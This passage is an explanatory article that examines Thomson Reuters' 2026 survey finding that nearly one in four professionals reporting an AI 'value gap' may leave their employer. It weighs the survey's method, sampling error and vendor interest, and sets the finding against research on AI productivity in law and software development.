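# The 2026 finding that nearly one in four professionals may quit over their employers' AI failures

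## The study, its publisher and the people it surveyed

On 23 June 2026 Human Resources Director (HRD), a trade publication for personnel managers, reported that nearly one in four professionals disappointed by their employer's handling of artificial intelligence (AI) were prepared to resign within two years. HRD's article, *Nearly 1 in 4 professionals may quit over AI failures*, summarized the *Future of Professionals Report 2026*, the fourth in an annual series, which Thomson Reuters had published the day before. Thomson Reuters is a Toronto company that sells information and software to lawyers, accountants and other professionals, and owns the Reuters news agency.

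For this edition, Thomson Reuters surveyed 1,816 people in 62 countries in March and April 2026. They work in law, tax, audit, accounting, compliance (keeping an organisation within the rules that bind it), risk and global trade (customs, tariffs and export rules). Of these, 74% use AI several times a week. Yet 91% believe their organisation gets less from AI than it could, according to the company's press release, *AI is Ready but Firms are Not* (2026). The company calls this shortfall a value gap. The one-in-four figure (24%) refers to people who report such a gap. The gap is a matter of opinion, because Thomson Reuters asked people how AI was working out where they work and did not audit the tools or the employers' accounts.

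### Firms and in-house departments

The respondents work in either professional firms or in-house departments. A professional firm, such as a law or accounting practice, sells its work to outside clients, often by the hour. An in-house department, such as a bank's legal team or a manufacturer's tax team, does similar work for the one organisation that employs it. Firms worry about clients and fees, while in-house departments worry about budget, headcount and their standing with the executives above them. In Thomson Reuters' *Actionable insights for corporate leaders* (2026), a companion paper to the main report, 60% of corporate staff reported financial pressure to move faster on AI, and 58% reported pressure from colleagues and executives elsewhere in the business. Thomson Reuters uses the word "organization" for both settings, so many of its overall percentages combine the two.

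Some respondents have two roles because their in-house departments also hire outside firms. The report gives several figures on what "corporate clients" expect from their lawyers and accountants. A footnote in the companion paper for tax and audit firms indicates that these clients are the survey's corporate respondents, answering as buyers.

Only the companion material gives the sizes of the main groups. Thomson Reuters' *Actionable insights for law firm leaders* (2026) reports 736 respondents at law firms, and Thomson Reuters' *Actionable insights for tax & audit firm leaders* (2026) reports 538 at tax and audit firms. The corporate paper reports 404 respondents.

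| Group | People | Share of the 1,816 | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law firms | 736 | 41% | 46 |
| Tax and audit firms | 538 | 30% | more than 40 |
| Corporate functions | 404 | 22% | 36 |
| Everyone else | 138 | 8% | not stated |

The last row is what remains after subtraction. It is presumably mostly government staff, whom Thomson Reuters mentions in its description of the sample without giving a number.

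Seven in ten respondents work at firms, and the sample includes few people from some of the seven listed fields. The corporate group contains 203 people in legal departments, 151 in tax, accounting and global trade, and 50 in risk and compliance. Thomson Reuters says in its tax and audit paper that tax and accounting staff make up 33% of the corporate group, which leaves roughly 18 people for global trade. Even if the company had drawn its respondents at random, a percentage based on 50 people would have a margin of error of up to 14 points either way, compared with about 2 points for the full sample. More than half of the corporate respondents work for organisations with annual revenue of $1 billion or more.

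### Gaps in the published method

The web edition of the report describes its method in two sentences, which cover the number of people surveyed, their fields, the dates, the kinds of employer and the number of countries. The landing page, Thomson Reuters' *The Future of Professionals*, has less detail under its "Methodology" heading. The corporate paper has the fullest note, which adds the breakdown of the 404. None of these notes gives the wording of the questions or explains how Thomson Reuters found its respondents, how many people it approached, or whether it weighted the answers by counting some groups more heavily to match the make-up of the professions.

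The most serious omission is probably how respondents were recruited. If many came from the company's customer lists, the sample would over-represent people who already use specialist software and have firm views about it. A commercial survey panel would also skew the sample, but in a direction that is harder to guess.

Weighting matters because the groups answered differently. An AI strategy is an organisation's stated plan for how it will use AI and how work should change as a result. Among all respondents whose organisation has one, 35% said that daily practice does not match it, which Thomson Reuters calls the strategy-execution gap. Among corporate staff, the share was 44%. A sample with more corporate staff would have produced a higher overall figure, and nobody outside the company can tell whether the actual mix resembles the professions at large. The geographic mix is also unclear.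 The 1,816 respondents came from 62 countries, an average of about 29 per country, and the method notes do not give a count for the United States, although the report's largest money estimate covers only that country.

The missing question wording matters to the headline because people can answer a question about leaving very differently depending on whether it mentions AI as the reason, offers a "maybe", or covers plans in general. The survey recorded intention to leave, meaning that people said they were considering or planning to leave their employer. It did not measure turnover (also called attrition), the share of staff who actually leave in a given period, or voluntary turnover, which counts only those who chose to leave.

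Thomson Reuters has published more detail about its other surveys. Its *2025 Government Legal Department Report* (2025) gives exact survey dates, names the in-house research team that ran the survey and states that all 150 respondents had held their positions for at least a year. The company's separate annual report on AI in professional services breaks down its legal respondents by firm size; Black (2026) noted that 45% came from firms with one to ten lawyers. TechRepublic's *Thomson Reuters' Future of Professionals Report Shows Cautious Optimism Toward AI* could quote a question from the 2024 edition's survey about how much of a team's work people or AI would be doing in one, three and five years.

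A last difficulty is that the 2026 report often does not make clear what the base of a percentage is, meaning the group it is taken from, such as everyone surveyed or only those who report a value gap. Some figures also disagree. The share of professionals who work somewhere whose approach to AI differs from their own preference is 35% in one passage and "nearly half" in another. In the main report, 78% of corporate clients call AI-enabled quality improvements very important or essential, and 6% get them from most providers. A page for the same study on the company's European website, Thomson Reuters' *The Future of Professionals Report 2026* (2026), gives 77% and 5%. The law firm paper gives the same two lower figures for the clients of law firms, so the European page may have used figures for this narrower group under a broader name. A one-point difference hardly matters, but a reader who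 cannot identify the base cannot safely combine two of these percentages, and the report's larger claims depend on combining them.

### What Thomson Reuters sells

Thomson Reuters' best-known legal product is Westlaw, a legal research database with editorial notes. The company sells its AI assistant, CoCounsel, partly on the basis that its answers cite Westlaw material a lawyer can check. In 2025 the company said it was investing $200 million a year in building AI into its products. Bad Faith, a newsletter on the business of legal AI, reported that CoCounsel passed one million users in February 2026, and that the share of the company's contract value tagged as including generative AI rose from 15% in late 2024 to 28% at the end of 2025.

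The report's vocabulary closely follows Thomson Reuters' sales material. Professional-grade AI is the general term for AI tools built for a profession on checked content, and Thomson Reuters markets its own version under the trademark "Fiduciary-Grade AI". (A fiduciary is someone with a legal duty to act in another's interest.) The press release defines the trademark by authoritative content, privacy and security, subject expertise, verifiable outputs and access to human support. In the survey, 96% of professionals wanted AI to protect confidential data, 94% wanted outputs grounded in authoritative content and 90% wanted reasoning they could explain and defend. The report presents these answers as the minimum conditions for Fiduciary-Grade AI. At one point the brand name replaces the survey category. According to the press release, nearly one in three users of "professional-grade" tools would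 refuse a job without them, but the report's key findings attribute the same result to users of "fiduciary-grade AI". Legal Tech Monitor (2026) remarked on how closely the findings match the way the company positions its products.

In the foreword, Steve Hasker, the chief executive, writes that the tools are ready and that improvements have failed to appear "because the organization did not change around it". A vendor also has an obvious reason to prefer that explanation to one in which the software disappointed people. The company has a similar commercial interest in shadow AI, which is staff use of AI tools that the employer has not approved and cannot see. About a third of respondents admit to it, and the company's proposed remedy includes buying approved professional-grade tools.

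A commercial interest can shape which questions a survey asks, who receives it and which results reach the headline, and the method notes give little detail on these points. That doesn't mean the 1,816 respondents misreported their own working lives. Parts of the report also do little to promote sales. Among people with access to professional-grade AI, 18% don't use it, and the head of the company's corporate division writes that the problem is one "that no software license alone will solve". It is sensible to treat the survey's descriptive results as provisional evidence, to be more careful with claims the more directly they encourage a purchase, and to look for outside data wherever they exist.

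### Earlier editions and their forecasts

The first edition of the series, in 2023, surveyed about 1,200 legal and tax professionals. Feldman reported in *Transformational* that more than two-thirds of them expected AI to have a high or transformational impact on their profession.

In 2024 the company began putting a dollar value on respondents' expectations. Respondents predicted that AI would free up four hours a week within a year, and Thomson Reuters' *Future of Professionals Report 2024* (2024) converted this into 200 hours a year and, for each American lawyer, $100,000 of new billable time. The saved time would produce that revenue only if clients bought more hours. Artificial Lawyer's *AI Will Save Lawyers Time* (2024) objected that the saved time could hurt firms' profits, or make no difference because lawyers must still bill enough hours to hit their targets.

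The 2025 edition surveyed 2,275 people and raised the forecast to five hours a week, which Thomson Reuters' *Future of Professionals 2025* (2025) gives as nearly 240 hours a year for legal professionals. That year's press release, Thomson Reuters' *The AI Adoption Reality Check* (2025), valued the time at $19,000 per professional and $32 billion a year in the United States, with $20 billion in the legal industry and $12 billion in accounting. Above the Law's *The AI Strategy Potluck* (2025) pointed out that the estimate assumes an hourly rate below $100, far less than most lawyers think their time is worth. Dividing $19,000 by 240 hours gives about $79. The 2024 figures imply $500 an hour, or about $133 billion a year for the 266 million hours that edition forecast for American lawyers. The implied value for American law therefore fell by roughly 85% between the two editions even though the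 forecast of hours rose, mainly because the company priced the time at lawyers' billing rates in 2024 and at an average across all its respondents in 2025. Either choice is defensible, but the dollar total depends far more on that choice than on the survey responses.

Hasker introduced the 2025 edition by claiming that the company was now quantifying AI's impact and no longer predicting it. Bad Faith also objects that the edition inferred benefits from respondents' beliefs and estimated revenue from the time they expected to save. It cites a later survey, Thomson Reuters' *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026), in which only 18% of respondents said their organisation collects data on its returns from AI. By Bad Faith's account, another 42% said it does not, and 40% did not know. This is a strong objection, because few of the people making the forecasts can have had measurements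 to base them on.

Bad Faith also emphasizes that the later survey omits the 240 hours and the $32 billion. That point is weaker, since the survey belongs to a different series. A more telling omission is in the 2026 *Future of Professionals* report, whose web edition gives no figure for the hours respondents had actually saved. The five-hour forecast was for the coming year, which ended during the months when Thomson Reuters was surveying them.

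### The chain of claims

The 2026 edition shifts its focus from gains to losses. *2026 Future of Professionals* (Runyon, 2026), the company's own summary, sets out most of the argument. It says that professionals use AI often but see a value gap because strategy does not reach their daily work, and that about a quarter of those who see the gap intend to leave. Some of them do leave, and each departure brings a replacement cost, the estimated cost to an employer of losing one person and bringing a successor up to speed. Thomson Reuters puts this at $232,000. The survey covered AI use, the value gap and intentions, but did not track whether respondents left their jobs.

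## What the one-in-four figure measures

The 24% in the headlines refers only to respondents who reported a value gap, who made up 91% of the 1,816 surveyed. Of that group, 24% said they were considering leaving their organisation within two years, and 13% within the next 12 months. LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Future of Professionals Report Warns of Widening Gap* (2026), by the legal journalist Bob Ambrogi, applies both percentages to the correct group, but several of Thomson Reuters' own pages apply the 24% to professionals in general.

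### How many people it covers

Ninety-one percent of 1,816 is about 1,653 people. The 24% of them who may leave within two years are about 397 people, or 22% of the whole sample (0.24 × 0.91 ≈ 0.22). The 13% who may leave within one year are about 215 people, or 12% of the sample. The 397 presumably include these 215, because somebody who may leave within one year may also leave within two. That leaves about 182 people who may leave in the second year.

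These counts assume that all 1,816 people answered both the question about the value gap and the question about leaving. Thomson Reuters has not published how many people answered each one. The 24% and 91% figures are also rounded, so even if everyone answered both questions, the true count could be anywhere from 386 to 407.

On its European site, Thomson Reuters wrote that "24% of professionals are considering leaving roles" that limit AI's potential, without giving the base for the percentage. The web page for Thomson Reuters' *Actionable insights for tax & audit firm leaders* (2026) also omits the base for that sector's figure of 29%. For the 24% figure, the omission makes little numerical difference, since 24% of the full sample would be 436 people, only 39 more than 397.

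The error is small because nearly everyone is in the base, but so broad a base is itself a problem. Thomson Reuters counts anyone who reports "some degree" of value gap. A partner who thinks the firm's research software could be a little better is in the same group as an accountant whose employer has bought no AI. HRD described the group as professionals who feel their employer is failing to deliver on AI, which is too strong for many of them. Among respondents whose organisation has a named AI strategy, 66% say AI is meeting or exceeding expectations. Only 9% of the whole sample reports no gap, so many people must both report a gap and think AI is at least meeting expectations.

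Thomson Reuters also describes the gap in different ways. Its press release defines it as the difference between what AI can do and what the organisation delivers. In one passage of the main report, the people expected to leave are those asking why AI is delivering for their organisation "but not for them personally", which sounds more like a complaint about pay or recognition. *What the "Future of Professionals" data says about the human side* (Runyon, 2026) describes the gap as one between stated AI strategy and daily execution, and says that more than 90% of professionals experience it. That can't be right, because only 35% of respondents at organisations with a strategy reported a strategy-execution gap. An employer who wanted to keep the 397 would need to know which of these complaints they had.

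### Plans, conditions and passing thoughts

Descriptions of leaving vary even more than descriptions of the gap. The strongest is in an article on Thomson Reuters' website, *What the Future of Professionals Report reveals about a profession under pressure*, which also includes the line "Talent is walking too".

| Where the wording appears | Wording | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters, main report | "considering leaving" | A thought, serious or not |
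| Thomson Reuters, another passage of the main report | "expects to leave" | A forecast of one's own behaviour |
| Thomson Reuters, press release | "would consider leaving", if the expected value does not appear | A thought that depends on a condition |
| Thomson Reuters, summary at the top of the press release | "at risk of losing 24% of talent" | A loss to the employer |
| Thomson Reuters, Australian site | "already considering leaving", "if the gap is not addressed" | A present thought with a condition attached |
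| Thomson Reuters, website article | "already planning to leave" | A present plan |
| HRD, opening sentence | "prepared to resign" | Readiness to act |
| HRD, headline | "may quit" | A possibility |

Someone who says they are considering leaving may have a plan to go, a condition for staying or only a passing thought, and each calls for a different response from their employer. For example, three tax managers might be disappointed with their firm's AI tools. The first has an interview at a competitor next week and will probably leave whatever the firm buys. The second intends to stay but would start looking if the tools were no better in a year, so decent software might be enough to keep them. The third had a frustrating afternoon with a chatbot and wondered, not very seriously, whether other firms have a better one. All three could truthfully tell a survey that they are considering leaving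 within two years, though only the first is planning to.

Thomson Reuters gives the fullest wording in its tax and audit paper, where 29% of professionals are "already considering leaving, or plan to do so within two years" unless the gap closes. This suggests that the company added together several answers, such as "already", "within 12 months" and "within two years", as it seems to have done with clients. In the law firm paper, 11% of in-house lawyers are already reconsidering their outside firms, and another 22% will do so within 12 months if they see no value from AI. If the question for staff had the same form, "do so" may mean "consider leaving" rather than "leave". The 24% would then include people who aren't considering leaving now but can imagine considering it by 2028.

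Until Thomson Reuters publishes the question, a cautious reading is that about 22% of respondents are considering a move, or can see themselves considering one, if AI at work does not improve. The phrase "at risk of losing 24% of talent" goes well beyond that, because it counts everyone who is considering a move as a potential loss and applies an average from 62 countries to each company. In a firm of 100 professionals who answered like the sample as a whole, about 22 would be in this group, and only turnover data could show how many of them were likely to resign.

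### Sampling error and who answered

Repeated surveys of a small part of a profession give slightly different answers because each includes different people. Statisticians call this sampling error. For a random sample, they usually calculate the margin of error as 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the percentage written as a decimal and n is the number of people. With p = 0.24 and n = 1,653, the margin is 0.021, or about 2 points either way. If Thomson Reuters had drawn its respondents at random, the range around the 24% would be 22% to 26%. The 1.96 is chosen so that, over many random samples, ranges calculated this way would contain the true figure about 95% of the time.

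By this measure the headline figure is fairly precise. But the formula accounts only for random sampling error, and Thomson Reuters has not said that it sampled randomly. It ran the 2023 edition as an online survey, and about half of the respondents were in the United States. If the 2026 edition worked in a similar way, the people who answered may have stronger feelings about AI than those who ignored the invitation.

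Suppose, as an invented example, that AI enthusiasts make up 40% of a profession but 60% of the people who answer a survey, and that 30% of enthusiasts and 15% of everyone else are considering leaving. The true figure for the profession is 21%, but the survey would find 24%, and its range of 22% to 26% would not include the true figure. Ten times as many respondents would shrink the margin of error to less than one point, but the estimate would still be about 24%. The survey could also produce too low a figure if people who were busy looking for a new job had no time to answer it.

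### Career stage and sector

Thomson Reuters gives separate figures for several groups, but never a complete set. The margins of error below again assume random sampling. The group sizes for the two kinds of firm assume that 91% of each group reported a value gap, because Thomson Reuters publishes that share only for the whole sample.

| Group | People (approximate) | Considering leaving within two years | Within 12 months |
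|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone with a value gap | 1,653 | 24% (±2) | 13% (±2) |
| Mid-career professionals | not stated | almost 30% | 14% |
| Corporate functions | 368 or 404 | 30% (±5) | not stated |
| Tax and audit firms | 490 | 29% (±4) | not stated |
| Law firms | 670 | not stated | 12% (±2) |

The corporate group has two possible sizes because Thomson Reuters does not make clear whether the 30% refers to all 404 corporate respondents or only to those with a value gap.

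Thomson Reuters identifies mid-career professionals as the greatest risk, arguing that they use AI most, matter most to daily operations and have the least patience with slow adoption. The figures support this only modestly. Among mid-career professionals, 14% are considering leaving within 12 months, compared with 13% of everyone with a value gap, a difference far too small to mean anything. Nearly all of the extra risk is in the second year, when intentions are likely to be vaguer. If the "almost three in ten" mid-career staff considering leaving within two years is taken as 29%, about 15% are considering leaving in the second year, compared with 11% of the whole group.

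The wording for this group is also conditional: they "would change jobs" within two years if AI falls short of their expectations. Thomson Reuters' *Future of Professionals 2026* (2026), an article introducing the study, includes this condition in one sentence but omits it from the next, which refers to "this level of exodus".

The missing two-year figure for law firms can be estimated. If the 30% and the 29% both refer to people with a value gap, corporate functions and tax and audit firms account for about 252 of the 397 people considering leaving. The other 145 would come from law firms and the small remainder of the sample, which together include about 795 people with a value gap, so about 18% of that combined group would be considering leaving. Even if nobody in the small remainder were considering leaving, the law firm figure would be only about 22%.

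This estimate would change if Thomson Reuters weighted the answers, or if lawyers report value gaps much less often than accountants do. Still, people at law firms, the largest group in the survey, seem noticeably less inclined to leave than the rest. A law firm that applied the one-in-four figure to its own staff would probably overestimate how many are thinking of leaving.

Thomson Reuters asked people to choose among three possible futures for AI in their work, and 7% preferred "AI to Reimagine", in which organisations rebuild their services around the technology. The company calls these people the most mobile, yet only one in five of them is considering a move within two years, below the 24% for everyone with a value gap. The one-in-five figure may be calculated from a different base. But 7% of the sample is only about 127 people, and the margin of error would be about 7 points, so the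 group is too small to rank against others with much confidence.

### The missing comparison

Even if the 24% figure were exactly right, it would not show that disappointing AI makes people want to leave, because some people are always thinking about leaving. Measuring the effect of a value gap would require comparing people who have one with similar people who don't. Thomson Reuters has not published a figure for the 9% of respondents without a gap, or for how many of the 397 would be considering a move anyway.

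The numbers in the next table are invented, except for the 24% and the 397. They show how the same survey result could come from a large effect of AI, a small one or none at all.

| Invented comparison | Large effect | Small effect | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considering leaving, with a value gap | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| Considering leaving, similar people without a gap | 6% | 20% | 24% |
| Difference | 18 points | 4 points | none |
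| Of the 397, people whose wish to leave the gap could explain | 298 | 66 | 0 |

An employer that completely closed the value gap might change the minds of three-quarters of the people thinking of leaving if the large effect were real, but it would not reduce their number if there were no effect.

Publishing the answers of the 9% would help only a little. They number about 163, so if 20% of them were considering leaving, the margin of error would be about 6 points either way. They also probably differ from the other respondents in other ways, since anyone who thinks their employer gets everything it could from AI is unusually lucky or content. Comparing people with a large gap to people with a small one would be more useful. If the wish to leave rose steadily with the size of the gap, the company's argument would be much stronger. The phrase "some degree" suggests that the survey may have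 recorded the size of each person's gap, in which case Thomson Reuters could make this comparison with data it already has.

Other surveys that don't mention AI give a rough idea of how many professionals think about leaving. Lawyers Weekly's *More than 20% of lawyers intend to leave their jobs this year* reports that 21% of Australian lawyers surveyed planned to leave their employer within 12 months. In the United States, Chambers' *Two-to-four-year associates represent biggest flight risk for top US firms* describes a survey of 8,200 associates, the salaried lawyers below partner level, at 82 leading firms. According to Above the Law's *Biglaw Culture Is Fueling the Associate Lateral Churn* (2026), one in ten first-year associates and one in five second-year associates planned to leave within two years.

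Accountants appear to be at least as inclined to leave their employers. *Global talent trends 2026* (2026), from the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants, found that 52% of 11,389 finance professionals expected their next career move to be outside their current organisation, though with no time limit. An earlier edition, which more closely matches the two-year window, found that 62% expected to move roles within two years and 58% expected their next role to be with another organisation. Since those shares total 120%, at least 20% of respondents must have given both answers. If the two answers were unrelated, the share giving both would be about 36%.

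These surveys cover different people in different countries, so subtracting one of their percentages from the 24% would be misleading. But they show that 24% over two years, or 13% over one, is not unusual. The figure was higher among Australian lawyers asked a plain question about leaving within 12 months than among professionals disappointed by AI.

The interpretation depends on the question Thomson Reuters asked. If it asked about leaving in general, its respondents are no more likely to want to leave than other professionals, and the survey shows no sign of an AI effect. The company has a better case if it asked only about leaving because of AI. Its sector papers use phrases such as "due to a gap" and "as a result", which suggest that it did. On this reading, the 24% excludes people who want to leave over pay or working hours, and a figure this high for a single cause would be striking.

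But people can easily agree with a reason when the question supplies it. Someone who already wants a new job and thinks the firm's AI tools are poor can honestly answer yes, even if better tools would not change their mind. ACCA found that respondents were more likely to expect to leave if they felt insecure in their jobs, were less engaged at work or were unhappy with their pay. These respondents may well be disappointed with their employer's AI too.

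The closest published comparison comes from law firms. Among lawyers and other staff whose preferred approach to AI differs from their firm's, 14% are considering leaving within 12 months, compared with 5% of those who agree with their firm. If the two groups were random samples of, say, 300 and 400 people, chance would be an unlikely explanation for the 9-point difference. But the comparison measures agreement with the firm's approach rather than the value gap, and a person can agree with that approach and still think the firm is getting too little from AI. The comparison also seems to leave some people out, possibly those whose firm has no AI strategy. The 14% and 5% could average to the 12% that Thomson Reuters reports for law firm staff with a value gap only if nearly four in five of those staff disagreed with their firm. The company gives two conflicting figures for the share of the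 whole sample who disagree, and the higher one is only "nearly half".

Even so, the 14% and 5% figures are the study's best evidence that attitudes to an employer's AI go together with thoughts of leaving. They don't show which comes first. Chambers found that associates were most likely to want to leave firms that had not delivered the culture they promised, and a lawyer who has lost faith in a firm for that reason may also have a low opinion of its AI plans.

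## Why frequent AI use yields less than professionals expect

In the 2026 survey, 74% of all respondents said they use AI several times a week and 44% several times a day, yet 91% reported a value gap. Thomson Reuters attributes the gap to organisations that bought AI tools without changing the work around them. One way to test that explanation is to follow a piece of work from when someone opens an AI tool to when an employer or client notices a difference.

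The gains from frequent AI use can be lost at any of several points. The tool has to make a task faster or better, and checking its output must not use up the time saved. Colleagues who handle the work next may have to change their habits, or the finished task will sit in a queue. The user has to spend the freed time on something useful, and the client has to receive a lower price or a better service.

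### A contract review billed by the hour

Suppose a manufacturer asks its law firm to review a supply agreement. An associate would normally need ten hours, and the firm charges $600 an hour, so the bill comes to $6,000. The rate is roughly the average for lawyers outside the 100 top-ranked American firms, according to Thomson Reuters' *2026 Report on the State of the US Legal Market* (2026). With an AI tool, the associate produces the review in two hours. (Thomson Reuters uses the same drop, from ten hours to two, to illustrate what AI can do.)

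The associate then spends two hours checking the result against the agreement and looking for clauses the tool missed. The job has taken four hours, which leaves six hours free. But the partner in charge still reads such reviews on Thursday afternoons, so the client gets the review no sooner. Any gain to the firm and the client depends on the bill and on how the associate spends the six hours.

| What happens | Client pays | Firm earns from the associate's ten hours |
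|---|---|---|
| No AI | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Hourly bill, no other paid work to do | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Hourly bill, six hours of paid work for someone else | $2,400 | $6,000 |
| Hourly bill, six more hours polishing the same review | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Fixed fee of $4,500, no other paid work to do | $4,500 | $4,500 |
| Fixed fee of $4,500, six hours of paid work for someone else | $4,500 | $8,100 |

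The firm earns more only if it charges a fixed fee and finds other work for the associate. If the associate spends six more hours polishing the review, neither side saves money, even though the associate can truthfully report using AI all day. If the firm bills by the hour and has no other work for the associate, the client saves $3,600 and the firm loses that amount. The client's legal department would be delighted with that result, but a partner at the firm might well say that AI was not delivering.

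The firm could try to recover the money by raising its rate. To earn $6,000 from four hours, it would have to charge $1,500 an hour, two and a half times the old rate. Large American firms raised their rates by a little over 7% on average in 2025, the fastest pace since at least the financial crisis of 2007–2009. Thomson Reuters doubts that clients would pay $2,000 an hour for an associate.

Firms have some protection because they rarely collect payment for every hour an associate works. On average, they collect 85.6% of the value of associates' time and write off the rest. In the example, the firm collects about $5,100 of the $6,000, so about 1.4 of the ten hours were already unpaid. If AI removes only those hours, the firm loses no revenue, but they make up less than a quarter of the six hours saved. Thomson Reuters calls this unpaid time a buffer and offers it as one reason firms have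 kept hiring while they buy AI.

An in-house lawyer doing the same review wouldn't bill for it. The six hours would go to the next contract, and the company would benefit if the backlog shrank. Its executives might still see the same headcount and budget and conclude that nothing had changed.

### Gains on single legal tasks

The best evidence that AI speeds up legal work comes from randomised trials, which decide by chance who gets the tool. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), law students completed realistic legal tasks, some with access to GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023. Graders marked the work without knowing who had used it. The students with GPT-4 were much faster, but their work was only slightly better, and not on every task. The weakest students improved most in quality, while slow and fast students saved about the same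 time.

Newer tools improved quality as well. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz and colleagues gave upper-level law students six tasks to do with no AI, with Vincent AI, or with o1-preview. Vincent AI is a legal tool that draws its answers from legal sources, and o1-preview is an OpenAI model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. Both tools significantly raised the quality of the work. The review *AI and jobs* (2025), however, reports that Vincent AI mainly improved speed and raised quality only modestly. Both tools are now well behind current ones, so the gains on a single task in late 2026 are probably larger.

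Not every AI feature saves time. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with 206 law students. In that experiment, AI highlighting of legal complaints cut the time needed by 30% with no measurable loss of quality, but AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. The highlights presumably pointed readers to the right passages, whereas a careful reader of a summary still has to go back to the original.

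The 2026 trial tested a tool that supplies highlights and citations to help reviewers check default judgments in debt lawsuits. Courts can enter these judgments when the person being sued does not respond. Reviewers using the tool were faster and more accurate. The researchers think theirs may be the first trial to find meaningful gains in both speed and accuracy on a legal task.

Checking AI output can take up much of the time the AI saves. One of the researchers behind the Vincent AI trial writes in Insurance Thought Leadership's *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work* that correcting AI-assisted work has often taken longer than doing the work directly, especially for highly skilled lawyers, though newer tools are changing that. LexisNexis' *Scaling up*, a mid-2026 survey of 543 legal professionals in the United Kingdom, found that 94% had adopted generative AI, yet concern about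 inaccurate output was, if anything, rising. LexisNexis, like its legal research competitor Thomson Reuters, has an interest in selling tools built on checked sources.

The trials therefore support the view that AI can make legal tasks faster, but students did most of the tasks. A trial also ends when the student hands in the work, so it doesn't cover the wait for a partner's review or the client's bill. The evidence for accountants is thinner. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* refers to studies of accountants that found gains, but it doesn't give the size of those gains.

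### What happens after the task is finished

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) shows how one person's gain from AI can fail to spread across an organisation. In the experiment, 66 large firms gave Microsoft's Copilot assistant to a random half of 7,137 workers in 2023 and 2024. Workers who used it in more than half of the weeks spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email (31% less). The average saving across everyone offered the tool, including those who hardly used it, was 1.3 hours a week.

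Time in meetings did not change, even though people used Copilot most often during video meetings. They also did not write noticeably more documents or take on different work. Dillon and colleagues conclude that workers changed the habits they controlled but not those that required coworkers' agreement. That fits the contract example, where the associate can read faster alone but cannot reschedule the partner's Thursday afternoon.

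The experiment also supports Thomson Reuters' view that employers matter. Average use ranged from 6% of weeks at one firm to 75% at another, and a worker's firm predicted use better than the worker's previous habits or industry did. The researchers could not observe why, but they suggest training and management as possible reasons.

The experiment probably understated the effect Copilot would have on organisations today, because the tool was new and the typical participant had only one close colleague who also had it. A team would struggle to redesign its work around software that most of its members lack. Even so, workers with more colleagues who had the tool showed much the same pattern. Microsoft makes Copilot and employed most of the researchers, so the finding of no change in meetings is more persuasive than a flattering result would have been.

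In *From Exposure to Adoption*, Henseke (2026) looked for changes in work using 2024 interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries, 12% of whom used generative AI in their jobs. Henseke found no detectable effect of adoption on whether workers said they had lost old tasks or gained new ones. The data predate the current tools and cover every occupation, so they are weak evidence about a law firm in 2026, but they suggest that jobs change more slowly than software use spreads. Danish research that Henseke cites is consistent with this. About 8% of chatbot users in that research reported entirely new tasks, rising to 17% where the employer actively promoted the tools.

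More recent evidence comes from software development, where work moves through a clear sequence of measurable stages. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, then compared their output. The tools ranged from autocomplete, which suggests code as someone types, to agents that work on a task alone.

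With all the tools combined, developers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. Commits, the bundles of changes that developers save to a project, rose by 180%. The number of projects they worked on rose by 50%, but releases, the versions published for people to use, rose by only 30%. The researchers also examined four large app marketplaces and found more new apps but no increase in total use of new apps.

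Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to human bottlenecks, because people still have to review code, combine it with other code and decide when it is ready. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI-produced work and the human effort that follows it, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. An elasticity of zero would mean the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, so 0.25 means extra code is a poor substitute for human review.

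A simplified version of their model with a single stage shows how tight this limit is. Let c be the amount of AI-assisted work and h the human effort that follows, both set to 1 at the start and given equal weight. An elasticity of 0.25 then gives

output = (½c⁻³ + ½h⁻³)^(−1/3)

If AI doubles c while h stays the same, output rises by about 21%, and even unlimited c would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are an assumption, and the full model has several stages, but the pattern holds for any elasticity below one. After a certain point, finished work can increase much further only if the human part speeds up or AI takes over some of it.

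The developers chose when to adopt the tools, so the comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. The study also leaves out software that companies build for their own use. Randomised trials do support the gains at the task level. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues found that 4,867 developers completed about 26% more tasks when they had an AI coding assistant, with a margin of error of about 20 points. Demirer and colleagues warn that their numbers may not carry over to other fields. A law firm has no equivalent of GitHub for repeating the measurement, but its work follows a similar sequence, in which associates draft, partners review and clients decide whether to act.

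### Why the price is slow to change

Hourly billing adds a financial obstacle to these practical ones, because a firm that works faster bills fewer hours. Thomson Reuters found that 90% of the money companies spend on outside lawyers is still billed under standard hourly arrangements. In the 2026 survey, 71% of in-house lawyers expected their outside firms to change how they charge as AI use grows, and only 15% expected fees to hold steady or rise. But Thomson Reuters reports that 62% of law firm respondents said their firm had not changed its pricing because of AI, while 28% said it had.

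Law firms and their clients each have a reason to delay new pricing. Firms complain that if they propose a fixed fee, the client's purchasing staff divide it by the likely number of hours and compare the result with last year's rate. Clients want firms to propose new prices, but most don't know whether their firms use AI, and more than 80% of senior corporate lawyers were not requiring them to. Some firms hope to argue that an hour of AI-assisted work is worth more because it contains more strategy and less drafting. Above the Law finds this unconvincing, since the partner's hours should have been strategic already and most of the hours saved would have been an associate's.

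The same incentives apply inside the firm. A lawyer whose bonus depends on billed hours has little reason to finish a job in four hours unless more work is waiting. Thomson Reuters similarly warns that a firm will struggle to move people towards advisory work if it still rewards hours spent on routine production.

But hourly billing cannot explain the whole value gap, because in-house departments don't bill their employers by the hour. Even if all of the roughly 163 people without a gap worked in corporate functions, the other 241 corporate respondents, or 60% of that group, would still have reported one.

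### The reasons professionals gave

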